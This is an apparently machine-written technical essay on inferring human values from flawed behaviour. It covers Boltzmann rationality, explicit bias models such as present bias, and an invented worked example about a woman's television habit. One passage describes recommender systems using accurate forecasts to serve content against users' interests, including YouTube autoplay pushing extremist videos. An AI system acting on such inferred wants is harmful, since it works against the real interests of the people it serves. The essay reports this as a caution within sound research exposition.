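# Human irrationality in value inference: noise, explicit error models and limited agency

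## Telling a person's mistakes from a person's values

Value inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do or judge. Economists do this when they use people's choices to estimate how much they care about leisure, and websites do it when they pick the next story or advertisement to show. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the score and searches for behaviour that earns a high one.

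People make mistakes, which makes it hard to infer their values from their actions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, trace many of these mistakes to lasting false beliefs, poor planning and recurring, predictable biases. An observer who assumes that every action shows what the person wants will
count the mistakes as wants. To allow for mistakes, the observer needs some view of which ones people make, and if that view is wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too.

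### Utility, policy and planner

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. In models that score each step, researchers usually call this number a reward. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability: V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ). For someone who cares only about money, in proportion to the amount, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ · (−10) + ½ · 20 = 5, and the same stakes with a two-thirds chance of losing are worth 0. The person need not do this arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising such an average.

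A policy is a rule for what someone does, or with what probability, in every situation, including situations that never come up. Between the utility function and the policy stands the planner, a term from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The planner is whatever process turns a person's utility function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. In one line:

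behaviour = planner(utility)

The observer wants to know the utility but sees only the left-hand side, and both terms on the right are unknown. It is a little like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name one of them. An error model is an assumption about the planner, and the simplest one is that the person makes no errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour fits any utility function if the planner can be anything, so the observer has to make some assumption of this kind.

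### Mara's television

Mara, an invented person, sets a lock on her television on each of ten mornings so that she will go to bed on time that night. She can override the lock, and on seven of the evenings she does so and watches another episode. On the other three she goes to bed on time. Does Mara value sleep or television?

Several pairs of planner and utility could explain her twenty acts. She may care more about sleep and lapse when the next episode is one button press away. She may care more about television and set the lock out of guilt about screens that she would disown if she thought it over, in which case her mistake is setting the lock in the mornings. Or she may falsely believe, for instance, that an episode lasts half an hour when it lasts an hour.

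Mara may also be making no mistake, if she wants one thing at breakfast and another at eleven at night and acts on what she wants at the time. Economists call this pattern time inconsistency: a person ranks the same two options differently depending on how near they are. Whether the pattern is irrational is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people change their minds, so preferences that conflict across two moments are no evidence of a contradiction at either moment. An economics paper, *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), suggests a way to decide which preferences should count. If temptation caused the switch, the earlier preferences seem the right standard; if new circumstances such as illness or parenthood caused it, the later ones do. This is sensible, but it helps only an observer who already knows the cause, and Mara's locks and episodes do not reveal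 it.

In an interview in Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Evans thought that in general this question is difficult or even impossible to settle from behaviour.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

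Random errors tend to average out over many choices. Suppose a person prefers A to B but chooses B by mistake 30 percent of the time, each mistake independent of the others, and an observer assumes that the person prefers whichever option they choose more often. The observer has a 30 percent chance of being wrong after one choice, about 8 percent after eleven, and less than 0.01 percent after 101. The observer does not need to know why the person makes mistakes, only that they happen less than half the time.

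A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so more data can make the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Suppose the person still prefers A, but something at the moment of choice pulls them towards B, and they choose B 70 percent of the time. The observer is then wrong with probability 70 percent after one choice, about 92 percent after eleven, and nearly 100 percent after a hundred and one.

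Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this a general form. With unlimited data, an observer settles on a utility function that satisfies

assumed planner(inferred utility) = actual planner(true utility)

If the observer's assumed planner matches the person's actual planner, the inferred utility can differ from the true one only in ways that the behaviour does not show. If the planners differ, the error about the planner can become an error in the inferred utility. In the example just given, the observer assumes a planner that takes the better option more often than not, but the actual planner takes the worse option, B, 70 percent of the time. The observer can therefore account for the choices only by ranking B above A.

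An observer who knows about a systematic error can correct for it case by case, which isn't possible with a random error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is as good as a perfect scale to anyone who knows about the two kilograms. But human errors are many and have no fixed size. Armstrong and Mindermann mention time inconsistency, loss aversion (weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain) and "hundreds of others", as well as forgetfulness, short planning horizons and false beliefs. Even well-known errors appear in some settings and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Yechiam and colleagues in which people showed no loss aversion when stakes were small or when gains and losses were repeated.

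### What the inference is for

How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled demonstrator can accept a false reward function if the machine copies well, but someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual preferences needs a correct one. Value inference for the second purpose has to recover values from flawed behaviour, and accurate prediction does not establish that it has done so.

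For example, a streaming service that predicts Mara will watch another episode will be right on seven evenings out of ten, and it may start the episode for her. If she values sleep, the service has used a good forecast to make her nights worse. Davey reports a similar real case, in which YouTube's autoplay queue began to offer the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial after she watched videos of Trump rallies for her research. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If it assumed that Mara values sleep and made the lock unbreakable, but she in fact values television, it would deprive her of seven enjoyable evenings out of ten.

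A good account must also support better choices than the person makes unaided. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues name helping people overcome their biases as the benefit of inferring biases and preferences together. This aim makes errors in the inference more harmful. A system that only copies Mara will do about as well by her as she does herself, even if it has misread her. But a system that tries to do better will depart from her behaviour wherever its estimate of her utility favours a different choice, and if the estimate is wrong, the harm comes from those departures.

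### From economic man to the regretful smoker

The idea that choices reveal what people want is much older than machine learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which preferences can be represented by a numerical utility, and Paul Samuelson recast utility in terms of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these works shifted economic modelling from how people reason to what they choose. Herbert Simon thought this left out the most important part. In 1955 he proposed replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have, an idea he later named bounded rationality. In the notation above, Simon wanted to restore the separate planner that revealed preference leaves out.

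Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the inverse problem into machine learning with a paper in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann summarize the methods that followed. The earliest looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which suits an expert who rarely errs. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues allowed a few other policies to do slightly better than the observed one. Two years later Ziebart and colleagues introduced the version that mostly replaced the others, in which the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its value. Under this rule, called softmax or Boltzmann rationality, people usually do what is best for them but sometimes, at random, do not.

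Evans and colleagues objected that softmax noise misrepresents human error. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A softmax model can predict the next cigarette very well, but it cannot represent someone doing something every day that they do not, on the whole, want to do. It therefore infers that the smoker likes smoking.

They also built a small demonstration in which an imaginary diner on a street grid eats at a donut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian cafe on one. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for donuts and the cafe trip counts as noise. Their own model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe. That is only slightly above even, and it rests on three invented trips. But it does establish that the most frequent choice need not be the inferred preference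 when the error model allows another explanation.

### Three accounts of the same evenings

The noise account is the standard one. Skalse and Abate list the three models on which most inverse reinforcement learning relies: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the closely related maximal causal entropy model. Behind these models is the broader view that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, the first of four theses that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out and disputes. Under the noise account, Mara's evenings alone suggest that she prefers television and that her three early nights were mistakes. If her mornings are counted too, sleep leads by thirteen to seven, and the episodes become the mistakes. The inference therefore depends heavily on whether setting a lock at breakfast and watching an episode at night count as choices between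 the same options.

Evans and his co-authors, the main proponents of explicit error models, draw on behavioural economics. They build particular errors into the planner, such as a steep preference for whatever is near or a false belief about which shop is open, and then estimate the errors and the utility together. Limited planning can be built in the same way. On this account, Mara's seven episodes may be lapses. In the morning both options are far off and sleep looks better to her, but at night the episode is close and she gives it too much weight. If lapses explain her behaviour poorly, the method can instead support the conclusion that she simply prefers television. It cannot identify an error that nobody thought to include.

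The third account, by Vanessa Kosoy, treats people as agents of limited but nonzero agency. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, regards irrationality in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) as some mixture of limited resources, error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, and noise or other effects from outside the person's thinking proper. Her approach looks for the goal that the person's whole policy serves unusually well, so it needs no catalogue of biases. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of her proposal, describes this as a comparison with policies drawn at random. The approach penalizes complicated goals, since otherwise the goal "do exactly what Mara did" would always score highest. Kosoy calls the aim superimitation, which means pursuing the same goals as the person but significantly better.

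On this view, Mara is an agent who pursues her goal imperfectly in the evenings, and the goal can be inferred from her mornings and evenings taken together. Kosoy separates errors from values mainly because people who learn of an irrational habit tend to change it, unless it is too minor to bother with. Mara fits that argument poorly, since her lock suggests that she knows what she does at night, and she still does it most nights. Kosoy grants that preferences that vary over time may require extending the theory. But she also thinks a person's successive selves may turn out to act as one agent, and she would start with a single-agent model and see where it fails.

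## People as maximisers who choose with random noise

The noise account usually takes the form of the Boltzmann model, whose name and mathematics come from the physics of gases. The probability that a person in situation s takes option a is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total utility the person can expect after taking a. The sum runs over every option b available in s, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 0 the person chooses every option with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

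For any two options the formula reduces to

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β · (Q(a) − Q(b))

so the odds depend only on the gap in value. With β at 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27 percent of the time if the gap is one unit, 5 percent if it is three units and less than 1 percent if it is five. An observer who knows the odds can run the calculation backwards and get the gap, though only as a multiple of 1/β. A careful person with a weak preference behaves exactly like a careless person with a strong one.

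### Four derivations of one formula

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists reached the formula from different starting points, and each derivation gives the randomness a different meaning.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on the other options available. A diner who picks soup twice as often as salad should still do so after the restaurant adds fish to the menu. Under this choice axiom, each option has a strength, and its probability is its share of the total strength. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a short proof that strength must be an exponential function of value if the ratio depends only on the difference in value, through some increasing function ψ. The ratio of soup to salad times the ratio of salad to fish must equal the ratio of soup to fish, so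 ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in value for the first two pairs. The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. Luce wanted to describe people, whereas Pitis proposes the axiom as a rule for designing artificial agents.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula in the 1970s by assuming that people make no mistakes. In his random utility model, an option's utility has one part that the observer can see and another that is hidden, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities), the chance that option a has the highest total is exactly its Boltzmann probability. A wider spread in the hidden parts means a lower β. On the evenings when Mara went to bed on time, she may have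 been tired, which would make going to bed the right choice.

Ziebart and colleagues, who made the model standard in inverse reinforcement learning, treated the randomness as the observer's ignorance. To assume as little as possible beyond the observed behaviour, they chose the probabilities that match it and have the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same principle to a person who settles for a good enough option. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the observer knows only that the person gets 1.5 on average. The person might split their choices evenly between the best option and the middle one, or take the best option three times in four and the worst one otherwise. The distribution with the highest entropy lies between these two. It gives the best option 61.6 percent,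 the middle one 26.8 percent and the worst 11.6 percent, which is the Boltzmann model with β at 0.83. The further the person's average falls below the value of the best option, the lower β is.

The fourth derivation turns the formula into a theory of limited thought. In the approach that Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) set out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, a person starts from a habit ρ, which gives each option a probability before any deliberation, and moving away from the habit takes effort. The person settles on the policy π that maximises

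Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − (1/β) · Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a) / ρ(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy between policy and habit, which measures how much information it takes to turn habit into policy. The solution makes π(a) proportional to ρ(a) · exp(β · Q(a)). As *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains, behaviour ranges from acting on habit, when a person has no resources for thought, to perfect optimisation when those resources are unlimited. For someone who starts out indifferent, the solution is the Boltzmann formula. In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay reached a closely related result for people who do not know what the options are worth and must give up some utility to learn about them.

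All four derivations lead to the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from choices alone which one is right. But they differ on whether anyone should correct the deviations. McFadden's chooser needs no help, and an assistant that put Mara in front of the television every evening would spoil three good decisions. In the fourth derivation, the person chooses as well as their limited thinking allows, so an assistant with more computing power could improve on their choices. If Mara's habit ρ, before any thought, is to watch on seven evenings in ten, her seven episodes are no evidence that she prefers television. An observer who uses the plain formula assumes that she has no such habit.

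### Why the model became the default

The Boltzmann model uses a single parameter to make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. The simplest alternative gives every mistake the same probability, which would make a driver as likely to steer off a bridge as to miss a turning.

The model also lets an observer learn from contradictory behaviour. If people never erred, each choice would prove that the chosen option was at least as good as the others, so Mara's evenings would prove that she is exactly indifferent. Under the Boltzmann model, every choice has some probability under every utility function, so the observer can apply Bayes' rule, multiplying each utility function's prior probability by the probability of the choice under that function. The calculation is often manageable. When the options form a fixed list and utility is a weighted sum of features, such as a route's length and safety,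 the likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, and standard methods can find the best-fitting weights. When the options are all the routes through a city, the sum in the denominator has too many terms to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Noise can help an observer infer what a person values. A perfectly rational person always picks A over B, whether A is slightly better or far better, but how often a noisy person picks A indicates how much better it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people in twenty small random environments and gave the observer the correct model of each person. After thirty steps, the observer knew more about the rewards of a noisy person with β = 10 than about those of a perfectly rational one. This advantage depends on the observer having the right model.

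Perhaps the best argument for the model is that it applies to many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call their general scheme reward-rational choice. The observer specifies the set of options C that the person chose from, and a grounding ψ that links each option to the course of events it stands for. The probability of choosing c is then proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the total reward of that course of events.

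In a comparison, C contains the two routes shown. In a demonstration, it contains every route the person could have shown. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen from all possible pushes, and the push is interpreted as the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to fit the push. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen it over doing nothing, which is evidence that stopping there was better than letting the robot go on. Jeon and colleagues extend the scheme to spoken instructions and to the state of a room, where a carpet without footprints suggests that the people who live there have avoided walking on it.

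All this evidence takes the same form, so the observer can multiply the probabilities together, with a separate β for each kind of evidence, provided that the choices are independent given the reward. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful at first and comparisons more useful later, for fine-tuning. Using both led to better decisions than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback. When the person did not choose from an explicit list, the observer must guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward.

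### Mara's twenty choices

Mara watched television on seven evenings and went to bed early on three. Based on these choices alone, the best estimate is that she values television more than an early night by ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85/β. The evidence is weak, because a person with no preference would watch television on at least seven evenings out of ten 17 percent of the time.

If the observer also counts the ten morning locks as choices of sleep, the estimate flips to ln(13/7)/β, or 0.62/β, in favour of sleep. This gives Mara a 65 percent chance of choosing sleep each time, morning or evening, but the probability that she sets ten locks in ten mornings is then 0.65¹⁰, or about 1 percent. Even given thirteen choices of sleep in total, the probability that they include all ten mornings is only about 1 in 650.

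Mara's mistakes cluster by time of day, whichever of her acts we count as mistakes. The pooled model treats each act as an independent draw with the same gap and the same β, so it could produce that cluster only by chance. Its 65 percent averages two situations in which she behaves very differently, so it is inaccurate for both.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves a related result for people who face temptation. In the economic model she analyses, a person first picks a menu, knowing that temptation lies ahead, and later picks an item from it. Mara's lock is an attempt to shorten the evening's menu. Milli shows that an observer who treats such a person as rational and ignores the temptation cannot recover their first-stage preferences. Milli instead recovers those preferences from the person's choices between menus.

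### A noise level for each kind of choice

The pooled estimate and any comparison between two of Mara's preferences assume that she is equally reliable in everything she does. If she drinks tea rather than coffee on nine mornings out of ten, tea leads by ln(9)/β, or 2.20/β, which is 2.6 times television's lead over sleep in the evenings. But she may just make fewer mistakes about her hot drink, and few people would conclude that she cares 2.6 times as much about it as about how she spends her evenings.

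Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore estimated β separately for each kind of feedback. They first gave a person a known reward to pursue, so that β was the only unknown in the formula, and then used the fitted β to infer other rewards. In simulations where people's choices followed the Boltzmann model, this worked about as well as knowing the correct β. When the simulated people were very noisy, it clearly beat the common practice of setting β to 1. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

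They also tried the method on seven volunteers, who demonstrated routes through a grid, which slippery controls made hard, and compared pairs of routes, which was easy. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of question to ask. The sample was small, and the method needs people to adopt a reward on request. They can do this in a grid game, but Mara can't be told to value sleep for a week so that someone can measure her β.

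Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic errors. Fitting β improved inference for people who care too little about the future and for people who attend only to the most intense moments, but not for optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. One reason is that the best-fitting β for an optimist varied with the reward, so a value measured on one task did not apply to others. Even where fitting helped, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

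If β can differ between mornings and evenings, the best fit for Mara changes to a preference for sleep, with a very high β in the mornings and a β of zero in the evenings, when she in effect tosses a coin. This makes her twenty choices about 450 times as likely as the best alternative in which she prefers television. But the result depends on the small number of evenings. Coin tosses produce at least seven episodes in ten evenings 17 percent of the time, but at least seventy in a hundred only about four times in 100,000. With two options, a person whose β is zero or more takes the worse one at most half the time in the long run.

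Other researchers have divided β more finely. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets it vary with the situation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of an option its own β and sets it to zero for features the person is not attending to, so the choice counts as no evidence about those features. Its program works out which features a person neglected while teaching a robot, asks about them and tells the person what to focus on. In simulation, these targeted questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the program could ask only a few. In a user study, targeting the questions and telling people what to focus on each helped.

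### Options that are nearly the same

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that, under Luce's axiom, adding a copy of an option changes the probabilities too much. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50 percent. If two routes almost identical to the right one are added, the left route's probability drops to 25 percent, although the person still faces much the same decision between left and right.

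LESS, a replacement for the Boltzmann model, lowers an option's weight as the number of similar options rises, so a cluster of near-copies counts roughly as one. An online experiment tested it on 77 people. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent of participants went left. Other participants saw three good routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The actual figure was 41 percent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one, though the group had only 37 people.

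This matters for inferring values because the strength of the evidence depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose the streaming service offers Mara twenty similar episodes each evening. If the observer counts them as one option, television leads by 0.85/β as before. If the observer counts them as twenty, going to bed is one of twenty-one options, yet Mara chooses it on three evenings in ten. The model then implies that she values sleep more than any single episode, by ln(20 · 3/7)/β, or 2.15/β, so the same ten evenings support the opposite conclusion.

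LESS reduces this problem but does not always give more consistent results. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm, then inferred their preferences using different random samples of alternative paths. For single demonstrations in a task about keeping coffee away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when the samples were small, but the difference disappeared with 300 paths or more. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Consistency is also a limited test because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

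### Deviations that persist

Neither of these changes lets an observer use one mistake to predict the next. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, a person's past choices carry no information about their future ones once the observer knows the reward and the situation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person only wants to get to the office quickly, the model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

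Laidlaw and Dragan solve this by applying the noise to whole policies. In their model, a person draws a policy π with probability proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average total reward, and then keeps to it. Four days on route A are now good evidence that the person's policy is to take route A. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies with roughly these probabilities.

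They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work together to deliver soup. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model predicted them almost as well as a program trained on recordings of other human players, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. An artificial teammate based on the new model also performed better, though its partner in that test was a simulated human.

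These results concern prediction when the reward is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inference of rewards, but they leave that to future work. The formula does suggest one way to improve inference, which is to limit how certain the observer can become. In the ordinary model, every further evening on which Mara watches an episode makes the observer more certain that she prefers television. If she instead drew her evening policy once and has kept to it, even a thousand evenings reveal only that one draw. Policies with higher reward are more probable, so a lasting habit of watching is still evidence that she prefers television, even if the habit is a mistake.

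### Values that the person has not worked out

A Boltzmann chooser picks options with probabilities that depend on their true values, however hard those values are to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that people often do not know these values because finding them takes effort. They describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when it is easy to find. If the route to the orange star becomes harder to find but not longer, the person goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann model cannot account for this switch, because the values have not changed.

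Jacob and colleagues simulated five walkers in a maze, who searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead. A Boltzmann model predicted the next move correctly 20 percent of the time, while their own model, which estimated how far each walker searched, was right 44 percent of the time. They generated the walks from their own model, so the test favours it, but the result shows how poorly a Boltzmann model can predict behaviour when limited search causes the errors.

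The information-cost derivation partly addresses this objection. In Matějka and McKay's model, the chooser starts out not knowing the values and incurs a cost to learn about them. But that cost depends only on the amount of information, so it is the same whether the relevant fact is written on the label or takes an hour to calculate.

People may also still be discovering what they like, as when a viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that Boltzmann rationality does not itself model learning. They replace the true values in the formula with the person's own estimates, which approach the true values over time. They prove that an observer can then use how often the viewer picks each option to estimate how much the viewer values it, with a guaranteed limit on the error.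 If the observer assumes only that the viewer's choices become nearly optimal on average, no method can guarantee more than finding the best option. The assumption about noise therefore lets the observer estimate how much the viewer prefers thrillers, but if that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

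## Modelling present bias and false beliefs explicitly

Explicit error models keep the Boltzmann formula but treat as noise only what the person's modelled mistakes leave unexplained.

### Inverting a model of a fallible planner

The observer begins by writing a program that chooses as a person might. In the version by Evans and colleagues, the program takes a utility function U, beliefs p (a probability for each possible state of the world), a discount rate k, a rationality parameter β and a type Y. The type records whether the person discounts the future and, if so, whether they foresee how discounting will affect their later choices. From these inputs, the program calculates a probability for every action in every situation.

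The observer then gives each of the five ingredients a prior. Evans and colleagues treated every value within a fixed range as equally probable beforehand. Finally, the observer takes the person's actual behaviour and applies Bayes' rule:

P(U, p, k, β, Y | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, k, β, Y) · P(U, p, k, β, Y)

The left-hand side is the joint posterior, which gives a probability for every combination of tastes, beliefs and biases. To find the probability that a diner prefers noodles to donuts, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which noodles have the higher utility. The joint posterior also shows how conclusions about the diner's tastes depend on their beliefs. For example, it may show that the diner probably loves noodles if they thought the noodle shop was open, but that their choice reveals nothing about their taste for noodles if they knew it was closed.

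Evans and colleagues wrote their planner in WebPPL, a programming language that carries out the inversion automatically. A simplified planner with discounting takes about twenty lines of code. A researcher can add another bias by changing those lines, without changing the inference.

### Discounting and self-knowledge

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is D days away counts for 1/(1 + kD) of its full value. In an example from the slides of Evans and colleagues, someone can have $70 in seven days or $80 in eight. With k at 1, these are worth 70/8 = $8.75 and 80/9 = $8.89 today, so the person plans to wait for the $80. A week later, the $70 is available immediately and the $80 is worth only 80/2 = $40, so the person takes the $70. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal because it shrinks a reward by the same fraction for each day of delay, which keeps the ratio between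 the two values constant.

Many economists use a simpler rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which separates now from later and treats all later times almost alike:

value today = u₀ + b · (δ·u₁ + δ²·u₂ + δ³·u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is tomorrow's and so on. δ is ordinary exponential discounting and is usually close to 1. A value of b below 1 represents present bias. Economists write b as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, David Laibson (2010) asks his audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, and then between the same two massages with both postponed by a week. If b is 0.5, δ is 1 and each minute is worth one unit, the first choice is between values of 15 and 10, and the second is between 7.5 and 10. The person therefore takes the short massage today but books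 the long one for next week.

A present-biased person's plans depend on how they expect to behave later. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) distinguished naive people, who do not foresee their later lapses, from sophisticated people, who do. The lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) define both types as having b below 1, and the sophisticated type as knowing that the same bias will govern every later choice.

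Evans and colleagues express the difference in one term of their planner. The expected utility of action a in situation s, viewed from a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the planner expects to do there. A naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if the later self will see things from today's distance. A sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, because by then the moment will be the present.

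Knowing about one's own present bias does not always help. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 4 if its owner opens it this week, 7 next week and 12 the week after, and the owner halves the value of anything in the future. Without the bias, the owner would wait for the 12. A naive owner plans to wait, since half of 12 is more than 4, but opens the bottle next week, because 7 is more than half of 12. A sophisticated owner foresees this, compares 4 now with half of 7, and opens the bottle immediately. An observer can therefore see three people with identical tastes open identical bottles in three different weeks. Rabin and O'Donoghue found more generally that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people take pleasures too early.

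### The donut shop on the way to the cafe

Evans and colleagues' street grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice starts along the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes one of the donut stores and she eats there instead. Her walk makes little sense if she simply wants donuts, since the other branch was closer to her starting point, or if she simply wants to eat at the cafe. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store.

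An example with invented numbers shows how both walks can come from the same tastes. Donuts are worth 4 on arrival, and the cafe meal is worth 10 one step after arrival. The donut store on the route is five steps away, the cafe is eight, and k is 1. At the start, donuts are worth 4/6 = 0.67 and the cafe 10/10 = 1, so Alice heads for the cafe. At the donut store's door, donuts are worth 4 and the cafe only 10/5 = 2, because its benefits are still four steps away. Alice buys donuts, which she did not expect because she is naive. Beth is sophisticated and knows at the start that the short route leads to donuts, worth 0.67. A detour that avoids the donut store adds two steps and makes the cafe worth 10/12 = 0.83, so she takes it.

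Under the model, Alice's walk implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. A single walk therefore restricts the utilities to a narrow range without determining either one. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe when she found out.

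Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 people each saw two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the cafe, and then one of the two walks. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they rated how plausible four explanations were. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth's.

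In the second experiment, participants saw none of the diner's earlier trips, and the diner might be misinformed. Thirty-one people explained a walk like Alice's in their own words, and 40 explained one like Beth's. For each walk, the model and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, which can explain the walks only if the utilities lie in that narrow band.

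In the third experiment, 50 people judged which preference was more likely from trips with two donut meals and one cafe meal. Fifty-four percent chose the cafe, close to the model's 59 percent. With so few judges, 54 percent is indistinguishable from an even split. Still, if people inferred preferences by counting meals, most would have chosen donuts. The model's figure depends on its priors, and it rises when very noisy choices have a lower prior probability.

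The diners are fictional, so nobody can check the model or the judges against a true preference. The experiments show that the method reaches conclusions people find natural, but people may misread one another in the same ways. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Mara's discounted sleep

Suppose Mara gets 6 units of utility from watching another episode and 10 from being well rested the next day, and she halves the value of anything in the future. In the evening, the episode is worth 6 to her and rest is worth 5, so she tends to watch. In the morning, both are in the future, so the episode is worth 3 and rest is worth 5, and she tends to set the lock. Her utilities are the same at both times. Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, illustrates the conflict with a comedy routine in which Night Guy stays up as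 late as he likes because getting up after five hours' sleep is Morning Guy's problem.

Adding Boltzmann noise turns these gaps into probabilities. An evening gap of 1 produces seven episodes in ten evenings if β is 0.85. The morning gap is 2, so the same β gives an 84 percent chance of a lock on any morning. The chance of locks on all ten mornings is then 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent under the pooled noise model. The present-bias model makes Mara's twenty choices about 170 times as likely as the pooled model does.

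Part of that improvement comes from having two gaps to adjust, where the pooled model has one. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for additional parameters, cuts the advantage to a factor of about 39. A model with separate noise levels for mornings and evenings also has two parameters, and it makes the twenty choices 2.4 times as likely as the present-bias model does. But the values 6, 10 and 0.5 were chosen for easy arithmetic. If the observer fitted them to Mara's behaviour, the present-bias model would fit better by a similarly small margin. Twenty choices are too few to decide between the two explanations.

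The locks are also evidence that Mara is sophisticated. A naive Mara would expect to feel at night as she does at breakfast, so she would see little need for a lock. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) showed that hyperbolic discounting gives people a motive to constrain their own future choices. Consumers in his model can do so by putting savings into an asset that takes time to sell.

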